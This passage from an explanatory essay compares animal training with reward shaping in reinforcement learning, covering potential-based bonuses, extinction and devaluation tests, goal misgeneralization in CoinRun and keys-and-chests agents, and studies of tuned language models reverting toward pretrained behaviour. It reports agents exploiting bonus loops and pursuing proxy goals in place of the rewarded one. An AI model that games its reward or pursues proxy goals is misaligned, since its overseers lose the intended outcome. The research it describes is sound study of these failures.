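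Experience can correct this head start. If the goal stops giving reward, the learner that started with higher estimates sees the value of B fall from 0.2 towards zero, as a click loses its value without food. The learner with the bonus still gets 0.19 each time it enters B, but its learned value for B falls towards −0.2, which cancels the bonus. Neither learner has a lasting reason to visit B. The plain bonus of 0.1 would keep rewarding visits for as long as the designer kept giving it.

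A trainer can't easily copy this kind of bonus with food, because she can't take the chicken back when the dog walks away from the cone. She could use tokens instead.

Wiewiora's proof of equivalence applies to learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action. Most current systems use neural networks, in which changing the estimate for one state also affects others. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. Wiewiora suggested that a designer with a table of estimates should set the starting values directly instead of adding a bonus, but that the bonus might still be useful where the states are continuous.

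### Stopping payment for early steps

When a trainer stops rewarding an early step, she still gives a full reward for the next one. Designers more often keep the task reward the same and gradually reduce the bonus. *CooT* (2025) describes this practice in Overcooked, a cooking game that rewards agents only for delivering a finished soup. Designers add rewards for intermediate steps early in training and then fade them out, partly because these rewards won't be available when the agents are tested.

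Fading the bonus doesn't always correct a learner that has already found a loop for collecting it. Suppose the designer lowers the plain bonus for entering B steadily from 0.1 to zero over 1,000 rounds of training. After about 120 rounds, the bonus falls below 0.088 and the direct route becomes the better choice. But a learner that has spent those rounds circling may never have reached the goal, so it has no learned value to guide it there. When the bonus is gone, it may be no closer to solving the task than when it started.

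A trainer is less likely to have this problem because she waits until the animal succeeds before she asks for more, whereas a fade in bonus rewards usually follows a timetable. *AtomicRL* (2026), a method for training robots to carry out long tasks, reduces its progress bonus linearly between two chosen points in training, either to zero or to a fixed fraction of its original size. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues that is closer to animal training, in which a "teacher" program adjusts the extra rewards as the learner's abilities change. Wang and colleagues reported better results than with hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a real vehicle.

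Designers can also make the task harder in stages, which they call curriculum learning. This is the nearest counterpart to a trainer gradually raising the requirement for a reward. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) studies it with a learner that has to choose a number close to a target. In one version, any improvement raises the reward, while in the other, the reward is almost zero unless the choice is already fairly close. A puppy that gets food only for touching a distant cone faces a problem like the second version, which is why the trainer first rewards it for touching her palm.

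Fading can also spoil the cancellation in a potential-based bonus. Suppose the weight on the bonus falls from 1 to 0.9 between the step into B and the step back to A. The learner gets 0.19 for entering but pays back only 0.18, which is worth 0.171 at the start, so the loop earns a profit of 0.019. Bahrpeyma explains that the designer has to fade the potential instead of the whole bonus:

F = γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s)

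where w is the weight when the learner leaves s and w′ is the weight when it arrives at s′. Entering B then pays 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.171, and the loop again earns nothing. A real fade is much slower than this, so the profit from any one loop would be tiny. If the bonus eventually disappears, the final reward function is also the one the designer wanted. The remaining danger is that the learner settles into bad behaviour on the way.

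A designer can use advice to influence which actions the learner tries, then fade it out, without changing the reward. Bahrpeyma describes a method of this kind by Behboudian and colleagues, who proved that under certain conditions the learner still finds a best policy even when the advice is misleading. They developed it after showing that an earlier method could change the best policy, though its inventors had claimed it could turn any advice into a bonus that left the best policy unchanged.

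### Choosing a potential

A designer can't use the theorem to choose a potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, even though the best policy stays the same.

In theory, the ideal potential is the correct value of each state. In the five-step example, this would be about 0.81 for A and 0.86 for B, rising to 1 for E. Every step towards the goal would then earn a bonus of exactly zero, and stepping back from B to A would earn −0.08, so the learner would find out at once that it had made a mistake. With this potential, the reward plus the bonus equals the prediction error of a learner whose values are already correct. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes an action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than expected, as essentially a shaped reward.

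Even this potential can work badly with the wrong starting estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested it on a 25-by-25 grid. If all estimates start at zero, a correct action brings zero reward, so its estimate stays the same as those of actions the learner hasn't tried. If the estimates in the five-step example started at −0.05 instead, the estimate for a correct step would rise above the others as soon as the learner tried it.

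Designers rarely know the correct values, so recent methods try to learn a potential during training. Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) used the learner's current estimate V as the potential. Bahrpeyma reports that this sped up training across a set of Atari games, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that it made learning worse in some environments. This method adds learned values to the reward, as Rigoli supposes animals do. But it also subtracts each state's value when the learner leaves that state, so no state becomes worth visiting for itself.

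*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a method that uses a model that interprets images and text to learn a potential, and keeps improving the potential during training. The best policy can stay the same despite these changes if the designer pairs the old and new potentials correctly and keeps the potential of final states at zero. Bahrpeyma lists the method's guarantee as claimed but not independently confirmed.

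Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid experiments show that a bonus can go wrong even when it has the right form. They compared potentials based on the straight-line distance to the goal with potentials based on the shortest path around obstacles, using ten runs per condition. In the lava task, agents reached the goal in 93 per cent of final tests with the shortest-path potential, 76 per cent with no bonus and 61 per cent with the straight-line potential. The straight-line potential was not reliably better or worse than no bonus, and only the shortest-path potential led agents towards the gap.

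The straight-line potential also made agents die more often early in training. Over the first 500,000 steps, 53 per cent of their episodes ended in lava, compared with 23 per cent without a bonus. The potentials were negative and rose towards zero at the goal. Lava also ended the episode, so its potential had to be zero too. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gave a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal brought the same total bonus, so the goal was still the better choice, but the agents had to learn this from episodes that ended in lava.

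In the task with a wall, some agents looped even though looping was not the best policy. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar reduced the area the agents could see from seven squares across to five, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while all ten runs without a bonus did. The potential gave a small bonus at every step, even for standing still, but this does not seem to fully explain the failures. Two of ten runs still failed when the researchers shifted the potential so that standing still brought a small penalty. An agent that goes round in circles may therefore have found the behaviour that brings the most reward, as the bicycle agent did, or it may have failed to learn which behaviour that is.

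## What the animal findings predict for shaped reinforcement learners

The animal experiments bear on how a learner treats an intermediate step after the reward that made the step worthwhile stops, loses its value or moves somewhere else. This is a different problem from that of an agent that rides in circles because it gets a bonus for circling, which has learned its reward function correctly. The table gives five predictions, each of which applies only to learners that resemble the animals in a particular way. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts.

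| Prediction | Animal basis | Condition on the learner | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| While learning continues, an intermediate state loses its learned value once the final reward stops | Horses and rats stopped working for sounds that no longer came before food | It keeps visiting the state, and the state carries no lasting bonus of its own | The value stays high after many unrewarded visits |
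| When learning stops, the trained pursuit persists | Extinction needs new experience, so a puppy's abandoned training steps can keep some value | Fixed weights and no memory of past failures | The pursuit fades as failures accumulate |
| Cached values outlast devaluation, but values computed from a model do not | Rats worked for a cue for pellets that had made them ill, while rats short of salt at once approached a lever they had avoided | It can discover the reward's new value away from the cue | A planner keeps pursuing the devalued reward, or a learner with only cached values drops it at once |
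| A cue that always went with reward attracts the learner when the two come apart | Sign-tracking rats go to the lever instead of the food tray | Training rarely or never separates the cue from the reward | The learner goes to the reward the first time they separate |
| Strong earlier tendencies intrude on trained behaviour | The Brelands' raccoon rubbed its coins and their pigs rooted theirs along the ground | It brings such tendencies to training, and something in the task evokes them | The trained behaviour stays stable, or gives way just as easily to arbitrary alternatives |

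### When the final reward stops

A learner that keeps a separate value for each state can hardly violate the first prediction, because its update rule lowers a state's value whenever the outcome is worse than predicted. A neural network might violate it, because similar states share weights. If a robot is no longer rewarded for delivering cups but is still rewarded for delivering plates, the value of holding a plate may keep the value of holding a cup from falling.

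The behaviour may persist even if the value falls. Many systems have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that learns values. Suppose the actor picks up a cup 99 per cent of the time and otherwise does something else, neither action now earns a reward, and the critic still predicts a reward of 0.5. The prediction error is then −0.5 whatever the agent does, so each action becomes less likely after the agent takes it. The usual method calculates the change in preference by multiplying the error by the probability of the action not taken. Picking up a cup therefore lowers the preference for cups by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, while doing something else raises it by 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. Over 100 typical choices, the preference falls by 99 × 0.005 = 0.495 and rises by 0.495, so on average it doesn't change.

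The agent may therefore still be picking up cups when the critic's estimate has fallen to zero. A dog in this position would get tired or find something better to do. A designer can imitate this by penalising effort or by adding a small reward for varied behaviour. A test of the first prediction should measure the critic's estimate and the agent's behaviour separately.

The closest experiment is in Brown and Young's (2026) *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them for another 3 million steps to find a different object. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, running 100 trials for each of 276 pairs. An agent that had learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still tended to go for blue objects and diamonds.

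This resembles the puppy that stops touching its trainer's palm before the touch has lost all its value. The second stage contained no blue diamonds, so the agent never reached one without getting a reward. An extinction test would leave the blue diamond in the maze and stop rewarding the agent for reaching it. Brown and Young trained some agents with a second, unrewarded object present but left those agents out of their analysis of persistence.

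Brown and Young's agents also showed something like the blocking that Burke and colleagues used with rats. When an agent learned to find a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew, but it learned much less about crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses. Red already led it to the goal, so it had little left to learn from the shape. The parallel supports using conditioning theory to predict what agents will pursue, although Brown and Young used only one simple agent design and trained each agent only once.

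For the simplest agents, the prediction about learners that have stopped learning follows logically. If a network has fixed weights and no memory, the same image always produces the same action probabilities, however many times the agent has failed. The reward is usually not among the network's inputs either, so the agent receives no signal that the reward has stopped.

A language model's weights are usually fixed when people use it, but it can read what has happened so far in a session. It might therefore stop taking a useless step after several failures, then try it again in the next session, when the record of those failures is gone. To test this, researchers could reward a model for an answer that requires it to consult a particular file, then make the file useless. They could then compare a copy that keeps learning with one whose weights are fixed, running both in long sessions and fresh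 ones. It is unclear whether anyone has run such an extinction test on a language model trained by reinforcement.

### When the reward loses its value

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test for artificial agents that is close to a devaluation experiment. It measures whether an agent uses a model of its surroundings to adapt to a local change. The agent first learns to reach two targets, which are worth 4 and 2 on average in the version that *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes. The rewards then change so that the second target becomes the better choice from most places, but the agent gets new experience only in a small area around the first target.

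An agent that plans should learn in that area that the first target has lost its value, and then head for the second target from everywhere else. An agent with only cached values would have to travel the old routes again to correct those values.

The results count against the simple form of the prediction. MuZero, which learns a model of its task and plans with it, did much better than a method that relied on cached values, but still fell well short of ideal planning. Two years later, *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) found that two other model-based deep-learning methods also adapted poorly. Having a model was evidently not enough to stop an agent from pursuing a devalued target.

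The agents may have failed to adapt partly because their models were out of date. Many agents store past experiences and keep training on them, so old experiences of a target with a high reward can outweigh a few new ones in which the reward was lower. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports that one such agent, DreamerV2, did adapt when it discarded outdated experiences from the area that had changed. The prediction should therefore also require that the agent's model reflects the reward's new value. These experiments are several years old and used simple tasks, so they are a poor guide to how well current systems adapt.

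An agent can also pass a devaluation test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses the successor representation, in which a learner stores how often it expects to reach each later state. The value of a state s is then

V(s) = sum of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the current reward there. Suppose M is 0.9 for getting from a click to chicken. If the value of chicken falls from 10 to −5, the value of the click falls from 9 to −4.5 at once, although the learner hasn't worked through any sequence of events. But if the trainer starts giving broccoli after the click, M stays wrong until the learner has heard more clicks. A designer who wants to detect planning should therefore change what leads to what, as well as what it is worth.

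Long training often makes animals' actions less sensitive to devaluation, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) notes, so one might expect the same of agents. But the evidence in people is weaker. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) cites five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy people through overtraining. Researchers also disagree about whether habits depend on cached values. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) mentions recent accounts in which repetition alone makes an action habitual. If those accounts are right, we can infer little from a habit about whether an agent still assigns a high value to the result.

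*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* also outlines a devaluation experiment for agents trained by consequences. It is unclear whether anyone has completed one on a language model trained by reinforcement. An experimenter could devalue a reward by telling the model that its points no longer count, but a model that then stopped earning them might only be following the instruction. A better design would compare the model with a copy that was given the same instruction but had never been reinforced for earning points. If only the reinforced model kept earning them, its training would be the likely cause.

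### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known evidence about cues that no longer accompany rewards comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Its agents played CoinRun, a video game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

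The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned reward in training. This differs from a loss of skill, such as falling into the first pit.

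The coin may have had a slight influence. The researchers measured how often agents touched an invisible coin, to find out how often they would hit it by accident. The agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at collecting it.

In another test, the agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem in 89 per cent of trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. González's rats had a similar problem when they were trained with a combined sound and light and then heard only the sound. In both cases, training had not established which feature mattered, so the response depended on the learner's own biases.

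### Keys that open nothing

In the keys-and-chests experiment, the agents moved through mazes collecting keys and opening chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. If each chest pays 1, the reward an agent can collect is

reward = the smaller of (keys collected, chests reached)

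In a training maze with, say, 5 keys and 10 chests, every extra key lets the agent open another chest, so an agent that collects all the keys and opens chests along the way will do well. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, any key after the fifth is useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent even spent the rest of a trial trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

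Langosco and colleagues report the agents' rewards over training, not how many keys they collected, so the agents are hard to compare precisely with Moos, the chimpanzee who earned 185 chips in ten minutes. Still, the agents kept collecting keys after they had enough for every chest in the maze, whereas Moos, if the magazine's figures are right, worked far less when he started with 30 free chips.

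Moos also had more reason to accumulate tokens, because he could spend his chips the next day, whereas an agent's spare keys were worth nothing once the trial ended. But Moos had often had chips to spare and could learn what they were worth, while the agents had trained only in mazes where keys were scarce. A closer comparison would start an agent with five keys in a maze with five chests. If it opened the chests without collecting more keys, its behaviour would depend on its supply, as Moos's did. The agents that tried to reach the pictures of keys may have been drawn to anything that looked like a key, whether or not they could collect it.

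In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested how much contrary experience prevents the problem. They rebuilt the keys-and-chests task so that most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes were like the test mazes. The proportion was about the same in a second task, where a simulated mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner. In a third task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 per cent was enough, which is closer to the earlier CoinRun result.

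Their theory explains why rare exceptions may not help. Suppose the score in each maze runs from 0 to 1, and only 1 per cent of mazes distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. An agent that pursues only the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops when the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, the agent can finish training still pursuing the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried methods that look for the mazes where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train it more on those. Similarly, a dog trainer who finds that a dog won't touch a cone from six metres away practises at that distance. In the corner-cheese task, all these methods worked when only 1 per cent of mazes separated the goals. In keys and chests, one did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score from what agents had already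 achieved, and they rarely opened many chests when chests were scarce. When the researchers supplied the correct best score, that method worked in all three tasks, even when as few as one maze in 100,000 separated the goals.

The coin experiment is still the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how a model can learn the wrong lesson from training. The later work refines the prediction. Whether an agent follows the cue depends on how often training separates the cue from the reward and how easy the cue is to learn.

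### Language models that revert

Developers first train a modern language model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then tune it on much smaller sets of examples to make it helpful or safe. If tuning is like the Brelands' training, and the behaviour learned in pretraining is like a raccoon's natural food-getting behaviour, a tuned model might drift back towards what it learned first.

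Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, looked for such a pull. They tuned models in stages and saved three versions of each. They then trained an earlier version on text from a later one, and a later version on text from an earlier one. In all 27 comparisons, covering three models and three datasets, the training error was lower when the model moved back towards its earlier state. Some differences were large, such as 0.23 against 0.32, but others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, so the error may have been lower simply because text from the earlier versions was easier to predict.

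In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first kind of example did better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse after the reversal. The decline then slowed, in the researchers' view because the models had nearly returned to their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

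Their explanation is that a model's fit to a large body of data is harder to disturb than its fit to a small one, as a stiff spring stretches less than a soft one under the same force. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as tuning, their theorem implies that a small disturbance would worsen the fit to the tuning data on the order of 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The theorem depends on assumptions about the data's distribution that they have not verified.

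The analogy with instinctive drift fails in several ways. The raccoon rubbed coins because they had come to signal food, but a language model has no feeding behaviour for a token to trigger. The raccoon also got worse while the Brelands were still rewarding it for dropping coins, whereas Ji and colleagues had to train their models in the opposite direction to make them revert. A model with fixed weights doesn't revert through use. The reversal is also ambiguous, since training on unsafe answers should make a model less safe whether or not it tends to return to its pretrained behaviour.

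A fairer test would keep rewarding the tuned behaviour and see whether the older behaviour returned anyway. It would also need a comparison behaviour that differed just as much from the tuned behaviour but was no closer to pretraining. If the model shifted as easily towards the comparison behaviour, there would be no sign of a special pull towards the older one. Ji and colleagues also tuned their models by having them imitate examples, not by reinforcement, so their results provide little direct evidence about shaping bonuses.

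*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the raccoon's situation, because an object in the task seems to evoke an earlier tendency. A language model moved around a grid towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. But objects that looked like goals and had no use in the task also influenced where it went. The paper suggests that the model had learned from its training text to associate things like keys with progress in games. The keys-and-chests agents had learned to collect keys in the task itself, whereas this model may have brought the tendency with it. An experimenter could test this by replacing the useless key with an equally noticeable object that has no such associations.

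### No hunger, and often no learning

Chicken affects a dog directly, because the dog tastes it and becomes less hungry. In most artificial systems, the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the agent's weights. After training ends, the CoinRun game may still add ten points when the agent collects a coin, but the points no longer affect it, so an experimenter who removes them takes nothing away from the agent.

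The agents also have no hunger or satiety. Wolfe's chimpanzees chose water chips when they were thirsty and peanut chips when they were hungry, but a coin in CoinRun is worth ten points to the agent on every trial. Experimenters therefore can't use satiation, the simplest way to devalue a reward. The test proposed for the Brelands' raccoon, in which it would be full of food and alone with its coins, has no equivalent for the keys-and-chests agent.

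A designer could give the agent something like needs by adding two inputs for the current value of food and water, and training it with many combinations of them. After training, the network could ignore food tokens when food was worth nothing, without any change to its weights. To imitate the salt experiment, the designer would leave one combination out of training, such as a high need for something that had always been harmful, and see whether the agent approached the signal for that thing the first time the need arose. Success would suggest that the agent combined its need with what it had learned about the signal, although it might only be generalising from similar combinations.

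Artificial agents have one advantage over animals as experimental subjects because a researcher can copy them exactly, then let one copy keep learning and fix the weights of another. A psychologist can't compare a rat that is losing interest in a click with a copy of the rat from before the click first went unrewarded. Comparing copies of an agent would make it easier to tell whether it still pursues a secondary reward because it unlearns slowly or because the pursuit doesn't depend on further reward.

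### A new end or an ambiguous lesson

The first reason to think these agents have acquired a new end is their competence. The keys-and-chests agent finds its way to keys in mazes it has never seen, even when collecting them delays its reward. On a dispositional theory of desire, this is close to wanting keys for themselves. Brown and Young's agents also had fairly consistent preferences. From three-quarters of an agent's choices, the researchers could predict which object it would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

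Treating the pursuit as a goal can also improve predictions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a systematically mistaken estimate of reward. If the agent comes to understand the world better, it will pursue the wrong thing more effectively. Someone who thought its behaviour was merely clumsy would expect it to pursue the wrong thing less.

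One reason to doubt that the agent came to value keys for themselves is that its training rewards barely distinguished collecting keys from opening chests. When keys are scarce, the two are almost the same task. The agent may have learned a policy that worked in those mazes, without there being any fact about which of the two the policy was for. The researchers found the difference only when they built mazes that separated the two tasks.

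CoinRun gives a further reason for doubt, because the agent's critic and policy had learned different things. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images of levels with and without a coin. The coin made no significant difference to its value estimates, which were highest near the wall at the end of the level. If reaching the wall had become the agent's goal, it should have stopped there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. It is hard to say whether the agent valued reaching the wall or moving right for itself, and "move right" may describe a tendency to act more than an outcome the agent was trying to bring about.

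Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test that compares how likely a path is if an agent is pursuing a goal with how likely it is if the agent is following a fixed rule. The test gave sensible results, but they ran it on paths constructed for the purpose in a simple grid, not on the agents from the games, so it doesn't settle whether those agents had goals.

The reward theory of desire also counts against the idea that the agent came to want keys for their own sake. Picking up a key never earned a reward of its own, so keys could affect learning only as predictors of chests. Once the weights are fixed, there is no learning signal, so it would be hard to conclude from the theory that the agent wants even the chests. This may be a reason to doubt that the theory applies to such agents, or that they want anything.

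Letting the agent resume learning in mazes with too many keys would show how persistent its preference for them is. If it stopped collecting spare keys, that would suggest its earlier behaviour came from outdated training. The correction might be slow, because collecting a useless key reduces the agent's return only slightly. With the discount used in the experiment, a 50-step detour reduces the value of a waiting chest by only about 5 per cent. An agent whose weights stay fixed never gets this correction, so the safest assumption is that it will go for the keys in the next maze.
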